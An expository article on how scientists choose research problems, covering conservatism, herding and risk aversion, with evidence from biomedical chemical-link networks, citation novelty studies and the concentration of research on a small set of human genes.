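# Conservatism, Herding and Risk Aversion in Scientists' Choice of Problems

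## How scientists choose problems and how their caution is measured

Problem choice is a scientist's or research group's decision about which question to work on next. Sociologists and philosophers of science have written about it since the 1950s. More recently, economists and data scientists have studied it using large databases of papers, grants and careers. Much of their work finds that researchers tend to stay close to what they and their colleagues already know, gather on the same topics, and avoid projects that may well fail. It is harder to say whether this is a fault, since somebody has to check and extend old results, and some popular topics are very good. "Caution" also covers several different habits, and most of the evidence comes from the published record, which leaves out many failed projects.

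### What goes into the choice

Curiosity and training both influence which problems scientists choose. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. Almost all of them stressed finding a good problem as well as solving it, and they typically traced their taste in problems to the laboratories where they had trained. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young men under other Nobel winners. One laureate recalled passing over an early assignment "about which there was no risk", a chemical analysis by an established method, for a subject nobody knew anything about.

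Scientists also need a way to approach a problem. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, observed in *You and Your Research* that nobody he knew of there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because "they had no attack on the problem." Whether scientists have one depends a good deal on equipment. The economists Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of genetically altered mice. A postdoctoral researcher could once spend a year trying to create one without success. Companies now make them to order and refund the fee if they fail, so experiments that depend on these mice are much safer choices than they were.

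Money, career stage and reputation matter too. A scientist with tenure, a permanent post, can survive a project that yields nothing, while one still working towards tenure may not. But seniority brings its own difficulties. Franzoni and Stephan quote an eminent scientist who changed fields at 55 and struggled for years to get funding and persuade people to join the work. The physicist Francis Halzen first proposed using detectors sunk in Antarctic ice to hunt for neutrinos, nearly massless particles from space, in a talk at a smallish conference in Poland. He chose it partly to protect his reputation in case the idea looked too wild.

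Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and scientists call coming second "getting scooped". Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the effects of being scooped in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, but Kellogg Insight (2025) reported that their projects were nearly 20 percent less likely to reach a top journal and drew 21 percent fewer citations. Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists who, according to iSchools, an association of information schools, substantially overestimated both the odds of being scooped and the harm it does.

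Recognition also tends to bring more recognition. Merton coined the term Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the way eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Researchers now apply the term to papers as well. Unknown scientists can't count on readers if they take up an odd question, as famous ones can, so they have a reason to pick a question that already has an audience.

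### Conservatism, herding and risk aversion

Conservatism is a preference for questions close to what people already know or already do. A scientist can be conservative in this sense without following others or avoiding risk. The immunologist James Allison, for example, had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's attack on tumors. By the mid-2000s, other cancer immunotherapies had disappointed or harmed people, clinicians were skeptical, and drug companies had lost interest. Allison carried on, working with a small biotech company. The resulting drug won US approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni and Stephan use his story to show that staying with a topic can be riskier than leaving it.

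Herding is choosing a topic because others have chosen it, when one's own evidence would not support the choice. Suppose a chemistry laboratory drops its long-standing work to study a material discovered last month, only because three rival laboratories have done so. Its own pilot tests gave it no reason to switch. The chemists have left a familiar topic for one that may yield nothing, so neither conservatism nor risk aversion explains their choice.

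Risk aversion is preferring a surer payoff to a less certain one of equal or higher average value. Suppose one project will certainly produce a result worth 10 units, and another has a one-in-five chance of a result worth 60. The second project is worth 12 on average, so a scientist who chooses the first is risk-averse. If the uncertain result were worth only 40, the average would be 8, and even a scientist indifferent to risk would choose the sure 10. Risk-averse work can still be new and done alone. A historian, for example, might choose to study an archive that nobody has read because it is bound to contain something publishable.

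A scientist's willingness to take risks probably depends on more than whether they are bold or timid by temperament. Franzoni and Stephan cite research on people in general in which stable personal attitudes account for only about half of the predictable variation in risk-taking. They expect scientists to be similar, though hardly anyone has tested this.

### Why a sensible choice can be poor for the field

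Researchers who study science have borrowed the terms "exploration" and "exploitation" from the management scholar James March. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, uses exploration to mean searching for new possibilities and exploitation to mean getting more out of known ones. An organization that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits gets stuck with a method that is merely adequate. March thought organizations tend to favor exploitation because its returns come sooner and are more certain, and because each success makes the familiar activity more rewarding to repeat.

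He also built a simulation in which the interests of individuals conflict with those of the group. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. They learn from a shared code, something like a company's official doctrine, which is revised toward the beliefs of whichever people are more accurate than it is. Individuals gain by adopting the code quickly, since it is closer to the truth than the average member's beliefs. But the code can improve only while some people disagree with it. When everyone conforms fast, the disagreement runs out early and the group settles on more errors than it does when members conform slowly.

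Franzoni and Stephan point out that a project with no result leaves science roughly where it was, minus the time and money, while the scientist who ran it may lose a grant or a job. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to explain why scientists don't simply reward bold attempts. Colleagues elsewhere see a scientist's results but not the effort or risk behind them, so they can't tell a failed risky project from a lack of effort. Rewarding output motivates scientists to work hard but also penalizes those whose risky projects fail. In one numerical example, the reward scheme that scientists prefer produces about 19 percent less scientific value than a planner seeking only scientific progress could achieve, but it leaves the scientists better off. The scientists in the model avoid risk to their livelihoods but don't dislike scientific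 risk itself.

Philosophers describe this as a gap between individual and collective rationality. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, credits the problem to Thomas Kuhn, who also wrote of an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, told Inside Science that scientists funded project by project have almost no way to spread their risks as a venture capitalist would. A scientist with a single grant may not survive one failure, though a field of a thousand groups can absorb many.

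### Four kinds of evidence

Most of the large studies count published papers. A common method scores each paper by how unusual its combinations of chemicals or cited journals are. Such scores can cover millions of papers, but they measure risk by departure from past work. Franzoni and Stephan note that they would have missed the risk in Allison's work.

Grant decisions come earlier in a project, so data on them include some ideas that later fail, but they omit ideas that scientists dropped after a first test or never dared to submit. Researchers also commonly start a project with money from an earlier grant and apply for more once the greatest risks have passed, so a proposal that looks safe may be for a project that was risky when it began.

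Surveys can get at motives, but they record beliefs, which can be far from accurate, as the structural biologists' exaggerated fear of losing races shows. Surveys can also leave out projects that were never published. In one survey that Franzoni and Stephan describe, scientists rated a paper of their own from 2009, so every project had gone well enough to be published. About 8 percent strongly agreed that their paper was in a high-risk, high-reward area, and almost a quarter agreed less strongly.

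Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but there are few of them. One at Harvard Medical School tested how reviewers score proposals of differing novelty. It covered only one institution, and it can't show what the applicants would have proposed if they had expected different reviewers.

### The projects that nobody sees

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used a network built from nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and found that only 14.2 percent of the chemical links in papers from 1983 to 2008 were new. They warned against treating this figure as the share of effort that went into looking for new links, because risky projects fail more often and failures tend to stay unpublished.

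Published papers can understate how often scientists choose risky problems. Suppose scientists start 100 risky projects and 100 safe ones, and publish results from 20 of the risky ones and 80 of the safe ones. Half of the projects they started were risky, but someone judging by the journals would estimate a fifth.

The same reasoning runs backwards. Let *p* be the risky share of published work, and let *k* be a risky project's chance of reaching print divided by a safe project's chance. The risky share of attempts is then *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). Here is what that gives when *p* is 14.2 percent, on the simplifying assumption that each new link was a separate project:

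| Risky project's chance of reaching print, relative to a safe one | Risky share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Equal | 14% |
| Half | 25% |
| A quarter | 40% |
| A tenth | 62% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Foster and colleagues had no data on failed projects, so they had to judge whether risky work brings enough citations to be worthwhile by considering how often it would need to succeed.

Direct counts of failures are rare because they require a record of every study from the start. In 2014, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found such a record at a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers who pass a competitive review. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, they traced 221 experiments conducted between 2002 and 2012. Roughly 60 percent of those with strong results had been published, compared with about half of those with mixed results and 20 percent of those with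 null results, where the data mostly failed to support the hypotheses. Null results made up 22 percent of all the experiments but less than 10 percent of the published ones.

Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers did not write them up, rather than because journals rejected them. Researchers had never written up 65 percent of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Franco and colleagues had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen believed that a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. Two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples.

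A null result in a survey experiment is only roughly comparable to a failed gamble, because the survey always yields data, whereas a chemist whose synthesis never works may have nothing to write up. More failed projects could well go unpublished in laboratory science. But the file drawer, as researchers call unpublished work, also holds dull successes, and their absence biases the record in the opposite direction. Merton reported that laureates and other eminent scientists often scrapped papers that they could easily have published but thought too slight.

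Anecdotes have the same gap. Allison is famous because his drug worked. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers recount Katalin Karikó's difficulties during her pioneering research on mRNA-based drugs, and she too is famous because her work succeeded. Few people write about the scientists who persisted just as long with a wrong idea.

If the odds of publication for risky work relative to safe work stay constant, a fall in the published share of risky work still reflects a fall in the share scientists attempt, though the actual share attempted remains unknown. Franzoni and Stephan also suggest looking at laboratory notes and at studies that researchers registered before starting, which would recover some of what is missing from the published record.

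### When a crowd is a fault

If half of a field works on one topic, the cause may be herding, or the topic may deserve the attention. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how promising the topic is that doesn't depend on how many people already work on it.

In a study of structural biology, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) compared protein structures by the scientific potential they had beforehand and found that the most promising ones drew the most competition. Researchers were therefore choosing sensible problems, though perhaps too many chose the same ones. Teams in the most competitive races finished faster but produced poorer structures, and Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving those structures at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

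Scientists can leave a topic unstudied because it offers little worth exploring, as with antigravity. Foster and colleagues counted the possible links between chemicals that nobody had yet published. There were 22 times as many of these as known links in 1983, and 188 times as many by 2008. They acknowledged that an overwhelming fraction might be physically impossible or not worth exploring, but still concluded that scientists were missing opportunities. That may be right, but a count of unpublished links can't show how many are worth exploring.

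Citations are a poor baseline because attention attracts more attention (the Matthew effect), so a crowded topic tends to look important just because it is crowded. Riskier work is also not necessarily better. Stephen Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, called the link between risk-taking and important discoveries a long-standing assumption and said he wasn't sure it was true.

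Whether the record weakens the case for human agenda-setting, which means leaving scientists to decide which questions a research effort will pursue, depends on how well the evidence meets these tests. So does whether AI systems would do any better. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and evaluate text, learn much of their science from what scientists chose to publish, which leaves out most of the failures.

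## Which chemical relationships biomedical researchers study

Biomedicine is a convenient field for measuring conservatism because librarians have already labeled its papers. In 1980, the US National Library of Medicine began tagging the papers in MEDLINE, its database of biomedical abstracts, with the chemicals they deal with. Foster and colleagues used these tags to show that when scientists study a pair of chemicals, the pair has already appeared together in earlier papers about six times in seven. They also argued that studying a new pair is not worth the risk for a scientist who wants citations, though this is harder to establish.

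### Turning abstracts into a network

Foster and colleagues built a network of chemicals using abstracts from 1934 to 2008, each tagged with at least two chemicals. Each chemical is a point, and a link joins any two chemicals tagged in the same paper. The link enters the network the year after the paper comes out and stays there. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links. The researchers concentrated their analysis on 1983 onwards to limit the distortion from the launch of the tagging system.

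Chemicals that often appear together form clusters that roughly match subfields. The researchers found these clusters with an algorithm that simulates a random walk along the links between chemicals. It groups chemicals together if the walk tends to stay among them.

They then assigned every link in every paper to one of five strategies:

- A *jump* involves at least one chemical that is new to the network.
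- A *new consolidation* joins two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A *new bridge* joins two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A *repeat consolidation* returns to a known link inside a cluster.
- A *repeat bridge* returns to a known link between clusters.

In 2007, for example, neuroscientists showed that NAP, a small protein fragment, protects nerve cells against the poison kainic acid. Both substances belonged to the same neurobiology cluster and no earlier paper had linked them, so this was a new consolidation. A paper on the same two substances the next year would have been a repeat consolidation.

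Repeats of both types made up 85.8 percent of all links from 1983 to 2008. New consolidations and new bridges together made up 12.4 percent, and jumps 1.8 percent. These shares hardly changed over the period.

The percentages refer to links, and one paper can contain many. A paper tagged with ten chemicals, for example, has 45 pairs. Foster and colleagues released these figures in a preprint before the *American Sociological Review* published the study in 2015. In its announcement, *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), the University of California, Los Angeles, where Foster had moved, counted papers instead and reported that more than 60 percent had no new connections. That leaves up to 40 percent with at least one, which makes biomedical researchers look much less timid than the 14.2 percent figure does. Both numbers can be right if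 a typical innovative paper adds a few new links to a much larger number of old ones. Accounts of the journal version also include the six-to-one ratio and the argument about risk.

### Steady shares and multiplying opportunities

The shares stayed flat while the number of untried links grew, which Foster and colleagues took to mean that scientists were not responding to new opportunities. To measure the effect, they modeled a single scientist who picks strategies at random. The chance of picking each strategy depends on the number of available links of that type, multiplied by a bias for or against the type. The model fits the record closely only if the bias toward repeating known links rises steeply over the years. The preference for new links inside a cluster over new links between clusters also rose, then may have leveled off.

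Much of the increase in the first bias is arithmetic, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals. Twice as many chemicals make about four times as many pairs, and the 181,078 chemicals in the 2008 network could form some 16.4 billion. To keep the bias constant, scientists would have had to shift a large part of their work to new pairs merely because more existed, whether or not the extra ones were worth studying. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports a similar pattern for links between compounds, genes and diseases, where researchers connect a small and fairly stable percentage of the facts available to them. The paper gives three possible reasons: lack of resources, lack of interest, and combinations that often give negative results. Only the first two leave much room for missed opportunities.

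The tags are also a crude record of what a paper is about. Two chemicals may appear together incidentally, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, and the library's tagging rules changed over time. A paper counted as repeating a known link can also report a real discovery. If a laboratory worked out a new step in how insulin makes cells absorb glucose, its paper would count only as a repeat, because many earlier papers have mentioned insulin and glucose together.

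### Whether a new link pays

Foster and colleagues found that when a strategy was one-tenth as common, papers using it received 2.26 more citations on average in the three years after publication. Citation counts also varied more among papers using rarer strategies.

To see whether the extra citations make up for the risk, they sorted whole papers into three groups. A *repeat* project contains no new links or chemicals, a *new* project has at least one new link between known chemicals, and a *jump* project has at least one new chemical. From 1983 to 2002, repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. A project that never gets into print earns nothing, so its expected citations are its chance of success multiplied by the average for its group. A new project therefore breaks even with a repeat project when

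*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38

Dividing 8.38 by 11.00 gives 0.76. A new project pays only if its chance of success is at least 76 percent of a repeat project's chance. For a jump, 8.38 divided by 12.90 gives 65 percent. The break-even points look like this for a few possible success rates:

| Repeat project's chance of success | New project needs at least | Jump project needs at least |
|---|---|---|
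| 90% | 69% | 58% |
| 80% | 61% | 52% |
| 60% | 46% | 39% |

Foster and colleagues thought that a new project was probably more than 24 percent less likely to succeed than a repeat one, and a jump more than 35 percent less likely, so they concluded that repeating is probably the best way to collect citations. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no failure rates to check it against.

The guess about new projects' chance of success also determines what needs explaining. If they are half as likely to succeed as repeat projects, scientists who care only about citations should never attempt them, and it is odd that so many do. If they are 80 percent as likely to succeed, they are the better bet, and we need to explain why scientists don't attempt more of them.

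The calculation also assumes that every project takes the same resources, though a chemist who can abandon a bad idea after two weeks loses much less than one who needs two years to find out. Being able to stop early would make new projects more attractive than the table suggests. On the other hand, the scientists who publish new links may be more talented or better funded than average, so an ordinary scientist who switched to new links might get fewer than 11 citations.

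Foster and colleagues assumed that new projects are a poor bet and suggested that scientists take them on for fame. "They are playing for posterity," Foster said of scientists who innovate. The team collected 241,176 papers by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, published in the 30 years before the award. Jumps and new consolidations were more common in these papers than in the literature as a whole. The difference was small in percentage points but large relative to how rare these strategies are. However, a list of prizewinners leaves out everyone who took the same gamble and lost. The preprint leaves open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are "simply luckier."

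### How much faster the search could have gone

Later in 2015, the same three researchers and the computer scientist Ian Foster examined how quickly scientists could have discovered the known network of chemical relationships if they had chosen other experiments (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues 2015, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*). They measured a chemical's importance by its number of links, and the difficulty of connecting two chemicals by the distance between them in the network. From about 30 years of papers and patents, they inferred that scientists mostly worked in the neighborhood of important molecules, and that this tendency grew stronger over time.

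The team used a supercomputer to test thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network. Scientists' actual strategy worked well early on, when most of the network was unknown, but poorly once the field had matured. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), experiments under the more efficient strategies became riskier over time and connected more distant chemicals, which is the opposite of what scientists do. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery by saving others from repeating them.

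Wang and Barabási (2021) report in *The Science of Science* that the best strategy for uncovering half of the network was nearly ten times as efficient as testing pairs at random. Real chemists don't choose pairs at random, so this figure doesn't measure how much efficiency they lose by being cautious. However, Rzhetsky and colleagues describe the better strategies as "much more efficient" for mature fields, which implies a substantial loss.

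The size of any loss also depends on how success is defined in the simulation. The science writer Philip Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that efficiency here means the number of experiments needed to find a given proportion of the links now in the network. A simulated scientist gets no credit for finding true links that real scientists haven't yet published, so the test probably undervalues strategies that search widely.

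Other assumptions probably favor wide searching. Every link counts the same, whether it connects a drug to the protein it acts on or two compounds that hardly anyone will use. If some molecules have many links because they are especially important to human health, it makes sense to spend more time on them. The measure also counts experiments without adjusting for their cost, so a quick test in a dish counts as much as a long study in animals. Ball calls the underlying definition of knowledge "very rough-and-ready", though the trends seem right to him.

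Rzhetsky and colleagues blame institutions for scientists' caution. They argue that if caution persists while opportunities and potential rewards grow, something must be holding scientists back, such as the pressure on young researchers to publish often. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Daniele Fanelli, who studied research practices at Stanford, praised the analysis and its recommendations but doubted this explanation. He pointed out that the study is observational and hadn't established that scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy "rather than a rational choice made in a scientific context."

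I think Fanelli is right about what the data can show.

A researcher may return to a well-known molecule because a tenure decision is near or because the last result looked shaky, and the database records the same link in either case. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor and prominent critic of unreliable research, told the same outlet that synthesis and stepwise progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. Evans has since offered a further explanation that has little to do with careers. In *A crowded frontier*, he argues that advances now circulate so quickly that scientists gather at the same frontier and imagine the same combinations.

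### Unusual combinations in the rest of science

Chemical tags are of little use for studying research in economics or astronomy, so researchers who want to cover all of science look at reference lists. If a paper cites two journals that other papers rarely cite together, it probably combines ideas from separate areas.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and three co-authors applied this method to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists, then estimated how often the pair would appear by chance by shuffling the citations while preserving the number each paper gave and received. A pair that appears more often than expected by chance gets a positive score and counts as conventional, while a negative score marks it as atypical. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*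 and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has many such pairs, so Uzzi and his co-authors summarized them with two scores. The median score measures how conventional most of the paper's pairs are, and the 10th-percentile score shows whether it also has some unusual ones. Fewer than 4 percent of papers in the 1980s and 1990s had a median below zero, but about 41 percent had a 10th-percentile score below zero. Most papers therefore rely on very familiar combinations, and a large minority add a few unusual ones.

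The papers that add a few strange pairs to a very conventional base do best. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, which means that they were among the top 5 percent by citations over eight years:

| | Some atypical pairs | Few or no atypical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the median paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than the median paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

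Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. Uzzi and his co-authors mention Newton, who presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry rather than the calculus he had newly developed. Teams seem to be better than individuals at combining conventional and atypical pairs. About half of papers with three or more authors had some atypical pairs, compared with 36 percent of single-author papers, and the teams' work was no less conventional overall.

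This makes the high share of repeat links in biomedicine look less worrying. If a paper had 44 old links and one new one, nearly all of its links would count as repeats, yet it would resemble the mixture that Uzzi and his co-authors found most successful. The comparison is loose, since they looked at combinations of journals rather than chemicals, and the hit rates don't prove that adding an unusual reference makes a paper better. But they suggest that a scientist can be conservative about most of a project and still do something new.

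Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter test. They scored each article on the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas. Their working paper, published in *Research Policy* in 2017, covers 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and follows their citations for 14 years. Only 11 percent of the articles made any new pair. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field.

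Highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1 percent in their field and year. For an article that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance, that means about 1.4 percent. The citation counts of highly novel articles also varied 15 percent more, which fits the idea that novelty is risky. These articles appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) 18 percent lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles. They were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own.

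Highly novel articles also took longer to be recognized. In the first three years, they were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel articles, which made new pairs but fell short of the top 1 percent in novelty, took at least nine years to show an advantage.

This delay affects the payoff calculation for chemical links, because Foster and colleagues counted only three years of citations. In that time, new papers received 1.31 times as many citations as repeat papers. If the ratio rose to 1.6 over a longer period, a new project would break even with about 63 percent of a repeat project's chance of success, instead of 76 percent. Nobody knows whether it rises that far, since Wang and colleagues measured novelty in journals rather than chemicals. A scientist whose grant is up for renewal after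 three years may also be unable to wait for the later citations.

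## Why a small set of human genes gets most of the research

Human genes offer a better test of whether scientists neglect worthwhile problems than untried chemical pairs, most of which may not be worth studying. About 20,000 genes carry instructions for making proteins, and most presumably do something in the body. Biologists have had a nearly complete list since the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, yet they still concentrate on the genes they knew well by then.

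### How unevenly scientists spread their attention

*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) ranked human genes by their number of papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Most genes had tens to low hundreds of papers, while a few had more than ten thousand. TP53, which helps prevent tumors, and EGFR, which several cancer drugs target, were among the genes with the most papers. Some papers mention TP53 only as a routine marker, so its total overstates the research on the gene itself.

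Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, tried to correct for this by dividing the credit for each paper among the proteins it mentions and removing more than 100 proteins that appear mostly in diagnostic tests. In 2022 the average protein had the equivalent of 277 papers and the median protein had 34. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would be 0 if every protein had equal attention and 1 if a single protein had it all. It fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022.

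These totals include decades of old papers, so they would change slowly even if scientists had changed their habits. But new papers followed the old pattern. A protein's total in 2013 predicted how much attention it would gain by 2022 with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

### Favorites that outlasted the genome project

The best-known evidence of this persistence concerns kinases, a family of 518 human enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, tracked the 50 kinases with the most papers up to 2002, the year biologists published a full list of the family. These 50 accounted for 84 percent of kinase papers up to 2002, 77 percent from 2003 to 2008, and 74 percent in 2009. The 300 kinases least studied as of 2002 accounted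 for only 5 percent of the papers in 2009. On average, each of the top 50 received about 90 times as many papers that year as each of the 300.

Aled Edwards, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, and the same co-authors summarized the work in a *Nature* commentary, *Too many roads not taken*. According to BioWorld, they said that more than 75 percent of protein research goes to the 10 percent of proteins known before the genome was mapped.

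Kinase research became slightly less concentrated, as the share of papers on kinases outside the top 50 rose from 16 to 26 percent. Three of those kinases, BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, became popular after geneticists linked them to disease. But among nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules, the same six accounted for 71 percent of papers in 1999 and 72 percent in 2009.

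### Predicting how much a gene is studied

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues asked whether they could predict a gene's popularity without knowing anything about its role in disease. They collected 430 properties of each gene and its products, such as the gene's length, how much RNA different tissues make from it, and how readily its protein dissolves in water. They trained a machine-learning model on 90 percent of the 12,948 genes with complete data, had it predict the number of papers on each gene in the other 10 percent, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

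They then added facts about each gene's research history, including research on its counterparts in other species, such as mice and flies:

| Information given to the model | Rank correlation with the actual number of papers |
|---|---|
| 15 most useful properties | 0.61 |
| All 430 properties | 0.64 |
| All properties, plus the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| All properties, plus the years of the first papers on its counterparts | 0.81 |
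| All properties, plus the number of papers on its counterparts | 0.87 |

The last figure is less impressive, since a gene that is heavily studied in mice will tend to be heavily studied in humans too. The 0.64 is more interesting. Many of the useful properties made a gene or its protein easier to detect with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, and the advantage of an early start seems to have lasted. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16 percent of the total but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

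If studying little-known genes harmed careers, junior scientists who published on them would be less likely to go on to run their own laboratories. Stoeger and colleagues looked for this pattern among authors who were not yet principal investigators, or heads of laboratories. They counted someone as a principal investigator after two papers as last author, because biologists usually list the head of the laboratory last. They then divided genes into fifths by how much attention each had received in earlier years.

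Authors who had worked on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to become principal investigators. The difference between authors in the middle fifth and the most popular fifth was much smaller. A young scientist may therefore hurt their chances by choosing an obscure gene but gain little by choosing a famous one over a moderately known one. But students who work on obscure genes may also train in smaller or poorer laboratories, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

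### Where little-known genes drop out

Many modern experiments can test almost every gene at once, and their "hits", the genes with statistically significant results, regularly include obscure ones. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) took the hits from 909 studies of four kinds from public databases and checked which ones appeared in each study's title or abstract.

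| Type of study | Studies | Different genes found as hits | Hits named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens, which disable genes to see what changes | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Transcriptomics, which measures changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Affinity purification, which finds proteins that bind to a chosen protein | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Genome-wide association, which links DNA variants to diseases and traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

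The low percentages mean little by themselves, because an abstract has room for only a few names. The choice of which hits to name matters more. The 18,295 transcriptomic hits had received about as much earlier research as human genes in general, but the 161 named in abstracts had received far more. Researchers doing the other kinds of study also favored well-known genes.

Most of this drop happens between the end of the experiment and the published paper, while the authors are deciding which hits to pursue and write about. Instruments can't explain it, since the experiments had already flagged the obscure genes. Instruments do contribute to the bias toward well-studied genes in genome-wide association studies, where the median hit was already better studied than 75 percent of genes. Later researchers didn't cause the drop either. When they cited the original studies, they named hits that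 were about as well known as the original authors' choices, or slightly less so.

Journal reviewers are harder to rule out as a cause. Authors write the title and abstract before review, but reviewers can ask for changes, and authors may choose familiar genes because they expect reviewers to doubt the others. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the exact step at which authors abandon a gene. Still, the abandoned genes resemble the null results that researchers never wrote up in Franco and colleagues' study.

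Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones, so researchers who worry that nobody will cite a paper on a less-studied gene are probably mistaken. The difference may partly reflect survivorship bias, if a paper on such a gene needs a more striking result to get published. For papers using the main genome-wide methods, Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations.

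Scientists also have a good reason to prefer familiar hits. Across 148 transcriptomic studies, 18,295 genes were a hit at least once, so being a hit does little to set a gene apart. If an experiment flags 500 genes and 100 of them are false positives, a gene that earlier work has tied to the same tissue is more likely to be a real hit, so it makes sense to investigate it first. Distrust of large-scale experiments is one of several explanations that Richardson and colleagues had no data to test.

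### Importance, tools and familiar biology

Importance to health only partly explains why scientists study some genes more than others. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or harm when a mutation disables them, but the gap in attention was far larger. Their model also predicted how much money the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links to disease raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. The links probably look like better predictors than they are, because scientists find more of them for genes they study more.

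Individual diseases show the same mismatch. Richardson and colleagues note that 44 percent of the genes on an NIH list of promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs had never appeared in the title or abstract of an Alzheimer's paper. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers had ignored genes flagged by genome-wide data unless the genes were already relatively well studied. The disease was new, so no long record of COVID-19 research could have shown which genes deserved attention, although nobody yet knew how important the ignored ones were. Together, the data rule out medical importance as the main explanation for which genes get studied.

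Scientists may also neglect some genes because they are harder to study. Eswaran and colleagues compared the 500 most-studied genes with a sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes were typically only about a quarter as active, worked in fewer tissues, and tended to have evolved more recently, so laboratory animals are less likely to have a useful counterpart. These differences would make many experiments harder, but they may better explain why scientists first passed over these genes than why they still do. Stoeger and colleagues calculated that 27 percent of genes had never received a full paper's worth of attention, and that data to help plan experiments already existed for 83 percent of those.

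Research tools probably help keep research focused on the same genes, and the best evidence comes from nuclear receptors. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing which natural molecules activated them. Drug companies searched across the family for chemical probes, compounds that switch a particular receptor on or off. Isserlin and colleagues found that by 2009 the 19 most-studied receptors all had a good probe, compared with 2 of the other 29. Interest in a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out. Probes that worked poorly in cells, or that nobody sold, made little difference.

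This is close to a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because companies may have searched longer for probes to the receptors that looked most promising. Isserlin and colleagues say they can't separate causation from correlation. Research on a gene can also lead to more tools for studying it. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether authors would name a hit was whether a major repository stocked a plasmid for it, a ring of DNA used to work with the gene. They suspect that laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study. Edwards told The Scientist that the case for making a new tool is "certainly a circular argument", because scientists justify the tool by the importance of its protein, and nobody can show that an unstudied protein is important.

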